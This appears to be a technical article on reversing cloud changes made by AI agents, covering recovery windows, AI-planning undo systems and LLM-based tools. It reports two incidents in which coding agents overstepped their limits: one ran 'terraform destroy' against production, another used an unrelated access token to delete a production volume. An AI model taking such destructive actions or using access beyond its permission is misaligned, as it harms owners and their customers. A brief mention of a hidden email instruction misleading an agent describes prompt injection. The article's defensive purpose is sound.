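### How long a deletion stays reversible

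While a recovery window is open, one call usually brings back the original resource. The result can still differ from the before-state:

| Deleted resource | Recovery window | Restoring call | What returns altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS key | Caller chooses 7–30 days; default 30 | `CancelKeyDeletion` | The key is disabled |
| Secrets Manager secret | Caller chooses 7–30 days; default 30; none after a forced deletion | `RestoreSecret` | Replicas in other regions don't return |
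| EBS volume in Recycle Bin | 1–7 days, if a retention rule covers it | `RestoreVolumeFromRecycleBin` | The volume isn't attached to a machine |
| EBS snapshot or machine image in Recycle Bin | 1–365 days, if a retention rule covers it | `RestoreSnapshotFromRecycleBin`, `RestoreImageFromRecycleBin` | An image may lack its snapshots if their window was shorter |
| Google Cloud project | 30 days | `projects.undelete` | Billing is off, and some stored data may be gone |
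| Google service account | 30 days | `serviceAccounts.undelete` | Nothing, if no new account has the same email |
| Cloud Storage object | 7–90 days if soft delete is on | `objects.restore` | New creation date, and sometimes a different storage class |
| Cloud KMS key version | 30 days by default | `cryptoKeyVersions.restore` | The version is disabled |

For AWS keys and secrets, the agent sets the length of the recovery window in its deletion request. A mistaken call with a 7-day window gives a team much less time to recover the resource than the default, and a team that reviews its agents' work once a month would miss the deadline. An undo program should therefore handle restorable resources in order of deadline, starting with the nearest even if the rest of the undo plan isn't ready.

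The replicas in the second row are easy to overlook. Secrets Manager won't delete a secret while copies of it exist in other regions, so the agent has to remove the copies first with `RemoveRegionsFromReplication`, which deletes them immediately. After restoring the secret, the program has to recreate the copies with `ReplicateSecretToRegions`.

AWS's Recycle Bin holds deleted volumes, snapshots and machine images, but only those that match a retention rule. According to AWS, a rule can select resources by tag or cover a whole region with exceptions. The `DeleteVolume` request doesn't show whether a rule applied, so the program has to check Recycle Bin for the volume. An agent that changed a volume's tags before deleting it may have unknowingly removed it from a rule's protection.

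According to AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin*, the `deleteVolume` event appears only after a volume is deleted from the bin, not when it enters the bin. An alert on that event would reach the team too late to restore the volume. The CloudTrail entry for the agent's own call should appear earlier and is the better trigger.

Restoring a Google project within the 30-day period may not recover everything in it. During that time the project's state is `DELETE_REQUESTED`, and its owner can restore it, according to Google Cloud's *Delete and restore projects*. But Google's *Create, shut down, and restore projects* says that resources in Cloud Storage and in Pub/Sub, Google's messaging service, disappear much sooner. A project restored on day 25 may come back with its machines and permissions but without its files. Some services also need a manual restart. Billing doesn't resume automatically,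 according to Oracle's *Deleting Google Cloud Projects*, so the undo plan needs a step for relinking the billing account.

Cloud Storage's soft delete feature keeps deleted objects for a set time. *Google Cloud Storageのバケットソフト削除を試してみる* (kobayashi, 2024) describes the same protection for whole buckets, where restoring a bucket makes it possible to restore its objects. Google Cloud's *Introducing Cloud Storage soft delete* estimates that about 10 million objects can be restored an hour, so a billion objects would take roughly four days. If deleted objects are kept for 7 days, a team would have about three days to notice the loss and start restoring them.

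The restored objects count as new and have new creation dates. If the bucket has a rule that deletes objects after a certain age, an object that was due to expire next week may now stay for another year. If the bucket uses Autoclass, which moves rarely used objects to cheaper storage, every restored object starts again in the standard class, and the bill rises for a while.

### The DataTalks.Club database

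In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, destroyed the production systems behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data engineering. The platform's owner, alexeyondata, describes the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files and records them in a state file.

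The owner had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the account as empty and began to create a second set of resources. The owner stopped it partway and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While the agent was deleting them with AWS's command-line tool, the owner copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with one that described the production system. It then said that `terraform destroy` would be cleaner than deleting resources individually, and ran it.

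That command deletes every resource listed in the state file. It removed the database, the network, the load balancers, the cluster that ran the application and the machine that gave administrators access. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Its automated snapshots disappeared too. RDS still listed an event for that day's 2 a.m. backup, but the backup was gone.

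AWS support confirmed that the API request was to delete everything. The post doesn't reproduce the request, but a `DeleteDBInstance` call with `skipFinalSnapshot` set to true and `deleteAutomatedBackups` either true or absent would fit. To get faster help, the owner had moved to a support plan that added about 10% to the AWS bill. Support found a snapshot that the owner couldn't see and made it available 24 hours after the deletion. The owner created a new database from it, in which one table had 1,943,200 rows. Terraform rebuilt the other resources fairly quickly from the configuration files.

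CloudTrail entries couldn't have supplied any of those rows. They could have helped most before `terraform destroy` ran, because the agent's task was itself to undo earlier changes. Each duplicate had a creation call logged that evening, with its new identifier in the response or its name in the request. The production resources had no such entry, so a list built from those calls would have contained only the duplicates. `terraform destroy` used a different list, which nobody checked against the creation calls.

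After the deletion, the owner spent part of the first hour searching the console for snapshots. The logged parameters of the database call would have shown whether any backup should exist. If they showed that RDS had kept none, the owner would have had reason to contact support immediately with the exact time and database name.

The owner now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and has switched on deletion protection, which makes AWS reject a deletion until a separate call turns the setting off. An agent that made that call would leave a warning in the log before it deleted anything. Every night, an automated job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query on it. Agents no longer run Terraform commands on the account.

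### The PocketOS volume on Railway

The second incident happened on Railway, a smaller hosting company with its own API and its own audit log. Neither CloudTrail nor Google's audit logs would have recorded it. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms, and its founder described the loss in a post that survives as a repost, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credentials problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one request:

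```
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

The volume held the production database. Crane writes that the deletion took 9 seconds and also removed the volume's backups, which Railway stored in the same place. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. Renters arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations, so Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from calendars, emails and Stripe payment histories. Customers who had joined since the old backup were missing from the database, but Stripe was still billing them.

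Railway later recovered the data, according to Abdelwahab's post for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copy it came from, but the most likely source is the offsite "disaster backups" Railway keeps of customers' data. Abdelwahab also explains the missing backups differently from Crane, saying that the deletion cascaded to them and made them look unavailable in the dashboard.

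Recovering the old data probably left more work to do. By then PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old copy, and its customers had been entering new bookings. Replacing that database with the recovered one would have erased those bookings, so somebody had to merge the two.

Railway says its audit entries record the event type, time, project, environment, actor and details of the changed resource. For PocketOS, the environment field could have shown within moments that the deletion had hit production rather than staging. Support staff also need the volume's identifier and the time of deletion to look for a surviving copy. The actor field might have been less useful, since the agent was using someone else's token.

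A log entry that recorded only a volume's deletion would not have shown whether anyone could reverse it. At the time, Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if a customer deleted it in the dashboard, but deleted it at once if the request came through the API. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway forum thread about a volume that disappeared on 13 April, an employee explained this difference and called API deletions immediate and permanent. The recovery for PocketOS suggests that "permanent" meant customers could not restore a volume themselves, and that Railway sometimes could. A team can include a support request in its undo plan, but it cannot know in advance whether the provider still has a copy.

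Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API and also delays the deletion of backups. A program that undoes changes on Railway therefore has to use the right restoring action within two days. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a user reported reattaching a deleted volume to a service to try to save it. Railway's tool listed the volume as attached and ready but still showed a deletion date of 23 July, and the user couldn't access the files.

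## Planning an undo from a formal model of the cloud API

Railway can reverse a deletion for 48 hours because it keeps the volume for that long. A customer can get similar protection without the provider's help by marking a resource as deleted and leaving it in place until somebody confirms the deletion. *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2012) describes an undo system for AWS that uses such marks. The system compares the present state of the resources with a saved one and searches for calls that would restore the saved state, instead of inverting logged calls.

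The group, most of whom worked at the Australian research institute NICTA, had run into the problem while developing a product on AWS. Failed tests left resources in arbitrary states, and someone had to clean them up.

In AI planning, a field much older than language models, a program called a planner takes a start state, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. For an undo, the start is the current state of the resources, the goal is the state they were in before the agent changed them, and the actions are the cloud API's operations.

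### A model, a checkpoint and a plan

Planners commonly read their input in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Each action in PDDL has a precondition, which must hold before the action can run, and an effect, which lists the facts that the action makes true or false. EC2 lets a customer change a machine's size only while the machine is stopped, and a PDDL version of that operation could look like this:

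```
(:action change-size
  :parameters   (?m - machine ?old ?new - size)
  :precondition (and (stopped ?m) (has-size ?m ?old))
  :effect       (and (has-size ?m ?new)
                     (not (has-size ?m ?old))))
```

Here is a small invented model with four operations, in plainer notation. It follows EC2's original network, in which stopping a machine also detached its Elastic IP:

```
stop(m)              needs    m running
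                     result   m stopped, any Elastic IP detached
start(m)             needs    m stopped
                     result   m running
change-size(m, x)    needs    m stopped
                     result   m has size x
associate(e, m)      needs    m running, e free
                     result   e attached to m
```

Before the work starts, an engineer records a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the resources' state. An agent then enlarges the machine:

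```
checkpoint:       i1 running, small, e1 attached
agent's calls:    stop(i1), change-size(i1, large), start(i1)
present state:    i1 running, large, e1 free

reversed calls:   stop(i1), change-size(i1, small), start(i1)
                  -> i1 running, small, e1 free

plan found:       stop(i1), change-size(i1, small), start(i1),
                  associate(e1, i1)
                  -> i1 running, small, e1 attached
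```

Inverting the log entries in reverse order leaves the address `e1` detached, because the agent never sent a call to detach it and the log has no such entry to invert. The planner finds the missing step, reattaching `e1`, because `e1` is attached in the checkpoint but free now.

The planner also has to put the steps in the right order. In the current state, the plan can start with either `stop` or `associate`. Attaching the address first satisfies part of the goal, but stopping the machine to resize it then detaches the address again. A plan that attaches the address last avoids the extra call.

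Because the planner compares two states, the number of calls in between doesn't affect the plan. If the agent had resized the machine ten times, the plan would still have four steps. The method also suits Auto Scaling groups, which Weber and colleagues cite as a case where reversing calls fails. If its model includes the group's rule, the planner can change the rule instead of terminating machines.

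Real calls can fail, so the group's model gives many operations two possible outcomes, success and failure. If a call fails but the goal is still reachable, the plan from their version of the planner includes another way to reach it.

### Checking whether an operation can be undone

A planner that finds no way back after the damage is little help. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, therefore added a checker that can warn a user before an irreversible call. Wada and Weber (2016), in *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System*, a patent on the checker, define the property it tests:

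```
operation a is undoable in state s if,
    for every state s' that a can produce from s,
    some sequence of operations leads from s' back to s
```

An operation is generally undoable if this holds for every state in which a caller can use it. If every operation in the model is generally undoable, so is any sequence of them, because a caller can undo the operations one at a time, starting with the last.

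The checker assumes the before-state is known and tests whether API calls can restore it, whereas the two-before-states test determines whether a log entry identifies the before-state. `DeleteRoute` fails the two-before-states test because its log entry lacks the route's target. But a checker that models both `DeleteRoute` and `CreateRoute` would classify the deletion as reversible, because `CreateRoute` can restore a route with any valid target. The undo works only if somebody has recorded the target.

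Taken literally, the definition would rule out undoing much of what EC2 does. For example, starting a stopped machine doesn't restore its old start time or its temporary public address. So the user first lists the properties an undo must restore, and the checker uses a reduced model, called a projection, that leaves out the rest. The answer may differ between a user who wants a machine with the same disk image and one who needs the same public hostname.

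The projection also leaves out failures that no API call can repair. A new resource sometimes stays in the state "initializing" indefinitely and stops responding to calls. If the model included this failure, the checker would have to reject every operation that could end that way. Leaving it out makes it possible for the checker to accept these operations, but the formal guarantee then holds only if the failure doesn't happen.

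Weber and colleagues describe two ways to use the checker. Offline, it tests every operation in every situation, which can produce warnings about situations that never arise. Online, it tests one operation in the account's present state just before the call. The online result is exact for that state, but reading the state of the resources first delays the call.

### Deletions that wait for a commit

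No search can find a way to undo a deletion that destroys data, so the group added a wrapper that intercepts commands between the user and AWS. When the user asks to delete a resource, the wrapper marks it for deletion and deletes it only when the user commits.

Data61 (2014), a research group at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, offered the system as a free extension to AWS's command-line tools. A user types `aws-checkpoint` before making changes, then either `aws-commit` to keep them or `aws-rollback` to reverse them. A fourth command, `aws-undelete`, removes the mark from a resource.

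In the group's own example, a machine `i1` is running with the Elastic IP `e1`, and an administrator terminates it. The rollback has three steps:

```
logged command:   terminate i1
plan found:       undelete i1
                  start i1
                  associate e1 to i1
```

The `start` step suggests that the wrapper had stopped the machine. The restored machine is the original, with its old identifier and disks, so nobody has to repair references to it. A marked Elastic IP likewise stays in the account, where no other customer can take it.

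AWS keeps charging the customer for marked resources until the commit. It charges for a stopped EC2 machine's disks, but not for computing. Marked resources can also block new ones. If an agent deletes a security group called `web` and then tries to create another with that name in the same VPC, AWS will reject the new group because the old one still exists.

The wrapper covers only commands typed into AWS's command-line tools. Marked resources remain visible in the web console, where a colleague could start using one or delete it permanently. The wrapper would not have saved the DataTalks.Club database, because Terraform sends its requests to AWS without going through the command-line tools, and the released system didn't support RDS. A team that wanted this protection for an agent would have to deny the agent permission to make real deletions, so that only the wrapper could make them. It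 would also have to reserve the commit command for a person, since an agent that believes it has finished may commit its own mistake.

### What the group modelled and measured

The group modelled 35 actions on virtual machines, disks and their snapshots, Elastic IPs, security groups, Auto Scaling groups and tags. For security groups, the model included only creation and deletion, so it could not restore individual firewall rules. It also left out access policies, DNS records and storage buckets, where an agent's mistakes can be among the most damaging. The released tool fully supported only virtual machines, disks and Elastic IPs.

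Planning an undo took much less time than carrying it out. In 2012, Weber and colleagues tested about 70 planning settings, and their chart shows planning times of no more than 2.5 seconds for plans of up to about 70 steps. Their practical cases never needed more than 20 steps. Carrying out a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds, so in ordinary cases, removing one step from the plan saves more time than speeding up the planner.

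In 2013, checking the whole model offline took 11.0 seconds and involved 1,330 planning problems. For this run, Weber and colleagues removed the unrepairable failures and a few properties from the model and added marked deletions. They also confirmed that some of their own routine tasks, such as enlarging a disk, adding a copy of a database server and changing the number of web servers, could be undone under a suitable projection. The result is of little use for judging the unmodified API, where deletions are final.

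Search time can grow exponentially with the size of a planning problem. Satyal, Weber and colleagues (2015) acknowledged that the earlier system eventually hit this limit, and they split the search into parallel parts. A later journal article, *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning* (2020), added an algorithm that produces a usable plan early and keeps improving it until it finds the best one or runs out of time. In its experiments, the parallel approach scaled better than the simple one and avoided the exponential growth. Scaling matters when an agent has changed hundreds of resources, but an operator still has to decide how long to wait for a better plan while the service is down.

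### A check that can miss a state

The checker can't test every state, because there may be infinitely many. Instead, it finds the calls that directly reverse an operation's effects, varies only the facts those calls involve, and sets all other facts to false. Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* that with this shortcut the result is no longer certain. Weber co-wrote the paper, so the criticism came partly from within the original group.

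The checker can miss a state in which an operation cannot be undone. Suppose an agent attaches a disk to a running machine, and the model allows the disk to be detached only while the machine is stopped. To undo the change, the machine must be stopped, the disk detached and the machine started again. The machine's temporary public address has nothing to do with attaching or detaching disks, so the checker sets "the machine has this address" to false. The test machine then has no address to lose, and the checker reports that the operation can be undone. A real machine with a temporary address would lose it when stopped, and no call would restore it.

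The checker can also report that an action can't be undone when it can, because it tests states that never occur. In Weber and colleagues' model, a stopped machine never has an Elastic IP, but the precondition for starting a machine didn't include this rule. The checker therefore tried a stopped machine with an address attached, found no way back to that impossible state, and reported that starting a machine can't be undone. They proposed that the provider or an administrator add such missing preconditions by hand.

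Daum and colleagues replaced the list of test states with contingent planning, in which the planner doesn't know the exact start state but can observe facts and choose its next step based on them. Suppose an API had two calls for starting a machine, one that also switched monitoring on and one that switched it off. Neither call would correctly undo every stop. A contingent plan would first read the monitoring setting and then pick the call that preserves it.

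The planner has to restore facts without knowing in advance which of them were true. Daum and colleagues solve this by adding bookkeeping to every fact p that the tested operation leaves alone:

```
at the start        note whether p is true or false; mark p "ok"
a call changes p    if p now has its noted value, mark it "ok"
                    otherwise remove the mark
goal                every such p is "ok", and the facts that the
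                    tested operation changed are back as they were
```

In the disk example, the planner has to allow for a machine with a temporary address. Stopping that machine removes the mark from its address, and no later call can restore the mark. The planner finds no complete plan, so the checker no longer approves the operation. The method also automatically works out which facts can never be true together and uses this to exclude many impossible states.

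Nobody can observe the old values of facts after the tested operation overwrites them, so Daum and colleagues run the planner once for each possible combination of old values. If every run finds a plan, the operation is undoable, but whoever carries out the undo still has to know which combination was the real one.

They tested both methods on two versions of the AWS model, one with the unwritten preconditions added and one without:

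| Method | With added preconditions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Original checker | All operations classified correctly, in 3 seconds | Some operations wrongly reported as impossible to undo, in 3 seconds |
| Contingent planning | All operations classified correctly, in 15.7 seconds | All operations classified correctly, in 15.3 seconds |

The original checker's only errors here came from the impossible states, not from the theoretical flaw. Contingent planning took about five times as long, but this hardly matters because a team runs the check only once per version of the model. Its positive answers are certain as long as the model is correct.

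One operation, creating an Auto Scaling group, was not undoable even with marked deletions. It met a weaker standard that Daum and colleagues call rectifiability, which requires every fact that was true before to be true again but allows new facts to remain. They consider this standard more relevant in practice because, in their formal setting, additional true facts never block a later action. In a cloud account, the standard could be dangerous because an open port or an extra permission is also an additional true fact. A rectifying plan could restore everything the agent removed but leave in place any ports it opened or permissions it added.

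The AWS model was an easy case, with an average of fewer than 10 facts relevant to undoing an operation and a maximum of 22. Daum and colleagues also tried 35 standard problem sets from planning competitions, which averaged about 174 relevant facts, and their method settled few or no cases in several of them. The method also did poorly at identifying the particular states in which an otherwise irreversible operation can be undone, which they think is probably the most useful answer in practice. A model that covered much more of AWS might have the same problems.

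### What the planner needs besides an audit log

The planner's goal is the state before the agent's changes, which a checkpoint supplies. No audit log entry serves as a checkpoint, so someone has to save the state before the agent starts work. The software that runs the agent could do this automatically before each task. Without a checkpoint, an AWS Config or Cloud Asset Inventory record from the right time might supply the goal, or a program could assemble one by searching backward through the log. A PDDL goal can leave some facts unspecified, so a value that the search fails to find need not block the rest of the plan.

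The group's checkpoints hold only the configuration that the API exposes. If an agent overwrites files on a disk, a rollback reattaches the disk with the new files on it. The group listed saving the internal state of resources as future work.

A checkpoint without a log has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show who made a change. `aws-rollback` reverts all changes since the checkpoint, including a machine that a colleague launched in the meantime. An undo program can combine the two sources:

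```
for each attribute that differs from the checkpoint:
    the agent's call set it, or the model shows that the
        call changed it as a side effect
        and nobody has changed it since    -> checkpoint value
    otherwise                              -> present value
```

This goal includes the lost Elastic IP, which doesn't appear in any logged request, and leaves the colleague's machine running. The planner must find calls that reach the goal without disturbing that machine.

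The second requirement, a correct model of the API, takes more work to meet. People have to write down what each operation needs and changes, including side effects that the documentation mentions only in passing, and update the model when the provider revises the API. The model of Elastic IPs in the first example is already out of date. AWS has since retired EC2's original network, and in a VPC an Elastic IP stays attached while the machine is stopped. Under the old model, a stopped machine can't have an address. A planner that used this model and followed the precondition that administrators had added by hand would detach the address before starting the machine and reattach it afterwards. That undo still works, though it interrupts the service for longer than necessary, but an outdated rule about which deletions are final would do more harm.

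CSIRO now lists the undo tool among its inactive projects. Anyone who revived it would have to update the old operations and add the missing ones, starting with firewall rules and access policies. A language model could propose inverse calls for operations that nobody has modelled, but the checker's guarantee would not cover them.

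## Language models that derive inverse calls

A formal planner can use only operations that somebody has modelled. A language model is trained on API documentation and code, so it can suggest a reversal for almost any call, but nothing in the suggestion shows whether the reversal will work.

### A table of undo calls that worked

*GoEx* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that runs actions proposed by a language model and lets the user reverse them afterwards. The theory is that people can judge a result more easily than the code that produces it. To undo a REST call, the usual kind of request to a web service, GoEx looks up its reversal in a table called the Reversion Set. If the table has no match, GoEx has the model write the reversing call. It then records whether the undo worked, for use the next time.

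Developers decide how closely a call must match the table. Matching the name may be enough for some operations, but `delete_slack_message` doesn't fully describe how to reverse `send_slack_message`, because the caller may also have to state how many messages to delete.

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that a reversal written by the model comes with no guarantee. They "allow the LLM to be wrong at most once" for each new operation. In a cloud account, one error can lose data permanently. If the model proposes `CreateVolume` as the reversal of `DeleteVolume`, the table can record the failure only after an agent has deleted a real disk and the undo has created an empty one. That record prevents the same loss from happening again, but every other destructive operation can cause its own loss before the table has an entry for it.

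The table can also record a success that doesn't hold in general. `CreateVolume` returns no error, so a program that checked only the response would mark it as a working undo. `DetachRolePolicy` may reverse `AttachRolePolicy` correctly for one role but still be unsafe for the next, which may have had the policy before the attach call.

For databases and files, GoEx can test a reversal before anyone relies on it. The model writes the action, the undo and a test, and GoEx runs them in an isolated container. Copying a whole database would use a lot of resources, so the model generates a bare-bones version from the schema. For files, GoEx copies the directory, runs the action and the undo on the copy, and compares the contents. A team could test AWS reversals in a similar way by changing throwaway resources in a spare account and then running the proposed reversals. Patil and colleagues don't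 describe such a test for REST calls, and they report no success rates for any kind of undo. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the model to the operations in it.

### Reading a change from CloudTrail

An undo program has to know what changed before it can reverse it. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, tested how well a language model can work this out from CloudTrail entries. Their system, NSync, keeps Terraform's configuration files up to date. If an engineer changes a resource in the AWS console, the files no longer match the account, and the next Terraform run may reverse the change. NSync reads the log and edits the files to include the change, rather than undoing it.

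NSync first discards read-only calls, keeps only the final success from a series of retries, and removes fields such as timestamps and request IDs. A language model then labels each remaining call as create, delete, update, attach, detach or unknown, and adds the type and identifier of each resource involved. The model is useful because an operation's name doesn't always show what the call does. For instance, `CreateTags` updates an existing resource, and `RunInstances` creates one.

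The labels let NSync reduce the log to its lasting effects. This invented log shows the rules at work:

```
log entry                          label                      kept
DescribeInstances                  (read)                     no
RunInstances    -> i-0a1           create instance i-0a1      yes
CreateTags      i-0a1              update instance i-0a1      no
AttachVolume    vol-0b2, i-0a1     attach vol-0b2, i-0a1      no
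DetachVolume    vol-0b2, i-0a1     detach vol-0b2, i-0a1      no
ModifySubnetAttribute subnet-0c3   update subnet subnet-0c3   no
DeleteSubnet    subnet-0c3         delete subnet subnet-0c3   yes
```

A creation makes later updates to the same resource redundant, because NSync can read the final settings from the live account. A deletion makes earlier updates redundant too. An attachment and a detachment of the same pair cancel out. If a resource has only updates, NSync keeps them. These rules depend on which events occurred and how many, so they mostly give the same result even if CloudTrail delivers the entries out of order.

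This summary is enough to reverse the creation, since `TerminateInstances` needs only `i-0a1`, but not to rebuild the subnet. If a colleague had changed the subnet's settings a week before the agent deleted it, the rebuilt subnet should have those settings, but NSync has dropped the entry that contains them. Removing timestamps causes a similar problem with overwrites, because a backward search for the old value has to start at the agent's first write to the setting.

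After summarizing the log, NSync drafts a change to the Terraform files. A read-only tool compares the draft with the live account and lists any resources that still don't match and where they are in the code. NSync then revises the draft, and another tool prompts the model to review all its edits for unnecessary ones. For each project, NSync also keeps a text file of lessons from successful runs, such as how to import a particular kind of resource into Terraform.

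### What NSync got right and wrong

Yang and colleagues tested NSync on real AWS deployments of five public Terraform projects, which ranged from 47 to 1,930 resources. They started with 763 of AWS's own operating scripts, narrowed them to 90 suitable scenarios, and added some of their own. A model wrote a changed configuration for each scenario, and they kept only the changes they could deploy and then reverse. The resulting 372 cases averaged about 8 to 10 calls that made changes, among hundreds or thousands of other events.

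In each case, NSync received the CloudTrail entries and the outdated files. An answer counted as correct if Terraform compared the edited files with the true state and proposed nothing except importing the new resources. The baseline was a general-purpose agent with the same language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ordinary tools for editing files and running commands.

| Share of cases solved | Baseline agent | NSync without saved lessons | NSync |
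|---|---|---|---|
| On a single attempt | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| In at least one of three attempts | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The single-attempt figure matters more for undoing cloud calls. An engineer can reject a bad edit to a file, but a wrong inverse call changes a live resource immediately, and there is no reference answer for picking the right attempt out of three. In 127 of the 372 cases, the change had already been reversed, so the correct response was to leave the files alone. A system that never edited anything should therefore have scored about 0.34.

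Two further tests on one of the projects each removed part of NSync. Without the labelling and summarizing steps, it still solved 98% of the cases within three attempts, though it used more computation. Without the tool that compares the draft with the live account, it solved only 60%. NSync could read the log imperfectly and still succeed because it could check its work against the resources' current state. An undo can't check an overwritten value this way because the live account no longer holds it.

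Most of NSync's remaining errors involved importing resources. In one case, the model put the two parts of an import identifier in the wrong order and never found the correct format. Inverse calls also depend on exact identifiers, so the same kind of error could make a call fail or, worse, act on the wrong resource.

The baseline agent sometimes concluded that applying the existing Terraform files would fix the mismatch. That was wrong in the test because it would have undone the change, but it is close to what an undo needs. For resources that Terraform manages, applying the old files restores many of the settings from before the change. It would not remove resources that an agent created outside Terraform, though NSync's summary could list them. It would also reverse any change that a colleague had made outside Terraform since the files were last updated.

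Yang and colleagues designed NSync on the assumption that every change belongs in the files, and they leave the question of which changes to reverse for future work. An undo system based on NSync would also need a way to separate the agent's calls from other people's, a source for values that the files lack, and the inverse calls in the right order. The 372 cases would be an easy test of such a system because Yang and colleagues excluded irreversible changes, such as enlarging an EBS volume.

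### Scoring a call before it runs

Another approach is to check for an inverse before the agent makes the call, while the before-state still exists. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a gate that blocks a call if it can't find a good enough way to reverse it. POLAR doesn't ask a language model for the reversal. A person writes down how the available operations relate to one another, using five kinds of relation. The AWS examples in this table are illustrations, since the tests covered other services:

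| Relation | Meaning | Score | Possible AWS example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `inverse_of` | Another call exactly restores the value | w | `CreateVolume`, reversed by `DeleteVolume` |
| `bounded_reversibility` | The operation can reverse itself while a condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 | `SetDesiredCapacity`, if the old size is known |
| `compensates` | Another call makes up for the change at a stated loss | w × (1 − loss) | `DeleteSecurityGroup`, because a new group has a different identifier |
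| `irreversibly_consumes` | The call uses up something that no call restores | 0 | `DeleteVolume` without a snapshot |
| `external_side_effect` | The effect reaches people or systems outside | 0 | SNS `Publish` |

The weight w, from just above 0 to 1, expresses the writer's confidence in the relation. A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. With invented weights, the calculation looks like this:

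```
CreateVolume           inverse, w = 1                      1.000
DeleteSecurityGroup    compensation, w = 0.95, loss = 0.10
                       0.95 × (1 − 0.10)                   0.855
both calls             min(1.000, 0.855)                   0.855   allowed

Publish                external side effect                0
all three calls        min(1.000, 0.855, 0)                0       blocked
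```

If the writer had set the loss at 0.20, deleting the group would have scored 0.76 and POLAR would have blocked it. The scores are a person's estimates, not measured probabilities of success. Kang and colleagues found only four values in the 979 approved plans they examined: 1.0, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81.

POLAR scores a plan by its weakest step, so losses don't add up. Deleting ten security groups would score 0.855, the same as deleting one, even though the undo would have to repair references to ten new identifiers. If the step scores were multiplied instead, ten deletions would score about 0.21. POLAR also calculates a cumulative loss, but uses it only to choose between recovery plans that have already passed.

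Writing the relations takes work, as does writing the registry of 536 tools on 20 MCP servers behind the tool that Waghmare and Sufi evaluated. Mistakes in the relations can be dangerous. If the writer lists a reversal for an operation's other effects but forgets that it also sends an email, POLAR may approve the operation.

### POLAR against a model's own judgement

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company. Six language models each attempted 50 tasks three times in every setting. For comparison, a second setup used a critic adapted from an earlier system called InferAct. In that setup, GPT-4o-mini read the conversation before each change and decided whether to allow it, without POLAR's relations. Averaging the published task scores over the six models gives these results:

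| Tasks | No gate | Model as critic | POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Retail | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Telecom | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

On airline tasks, POLAR scored higher than the critic with all six models. It scored lower in 10 of the other 12 combinations of model and task type. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders because it classed them as external side effects. Customers may well have asked for those returns, so blocking them could explain the low scores. A cloud agent would have the same problem whenever its task was to delete something.

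The airline gain may have little to do with finding inverses. In separate runs with one model, Kang and colleagues switched off every relation except `inverse_of`. The airline's tools have no exact inverses, so POLAR blocked nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full set of relations. Apparently, a weak agent that makes many wrong changes can score higher when most of its changes are blocked.

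The benchmark also measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, and POLAR never ran the inverse calls it found. POLAR's main advantage for an undo is that it checks a call before the call runs, when it can still read facts that the log entry won't show later, such as whether a role already has a policy. It reads the benchmark's database at every turn, and a cloud version could save that data as the before-state.

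### Searching the documentation for reversals

El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, start from the other end, after an agent has left its task. An instruction hidden in an email might have misled it, for example. A separate detector points to the step where the trouble may have started, and a small language model then works backwards through the agent's steps:

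```
for each step, going backwards:
    does the step fit the task?            yes -> previous step
    which writes succeeded in this step?   none -> previous step
    which applications did they affect?    fetch the documentation
    which writes can a call reverse?       sort them into two lists
stop after several steps in a row that fit the task

no writes found     -> restart the agent from before the first bad step
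any write found     -> report to a person
```

El Hamraoui and colleagues call a write irreversible if no available operation can restore the earlier state using only the information at hand. An undo therefore needs both a suitable call and the values to put in it, so `DeleteRoute` is reversible if somebody saved the route's target and irreversible otherwise. API documentation can show that `CreateRoute` exists, but it doesn't contain the deleted route's target.

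They trained two small models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that earn a higher score. Part of the score came from a larger model that judged the content of the answers. Training raised the judge's rating of the better model only from 0.72 to 0.78 on the 20 test prompts about reversibility, compared with a rise from 0.53 to 0.90 for listing the writes in a step. The 0.78 is uncertain because the judge isn't an expert on the APIs and may not notice when the small model proposes a reversing call that doesn't exist.

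A program can catch some of these inventions without a judge by rejecting any call whose name or parameters don't appear in AWS's machine-readable API descriptions. For example, it would reject `UndeleteVolume`, which EC2 doesn't offer. This check misses real operations that are the wrong inverse.

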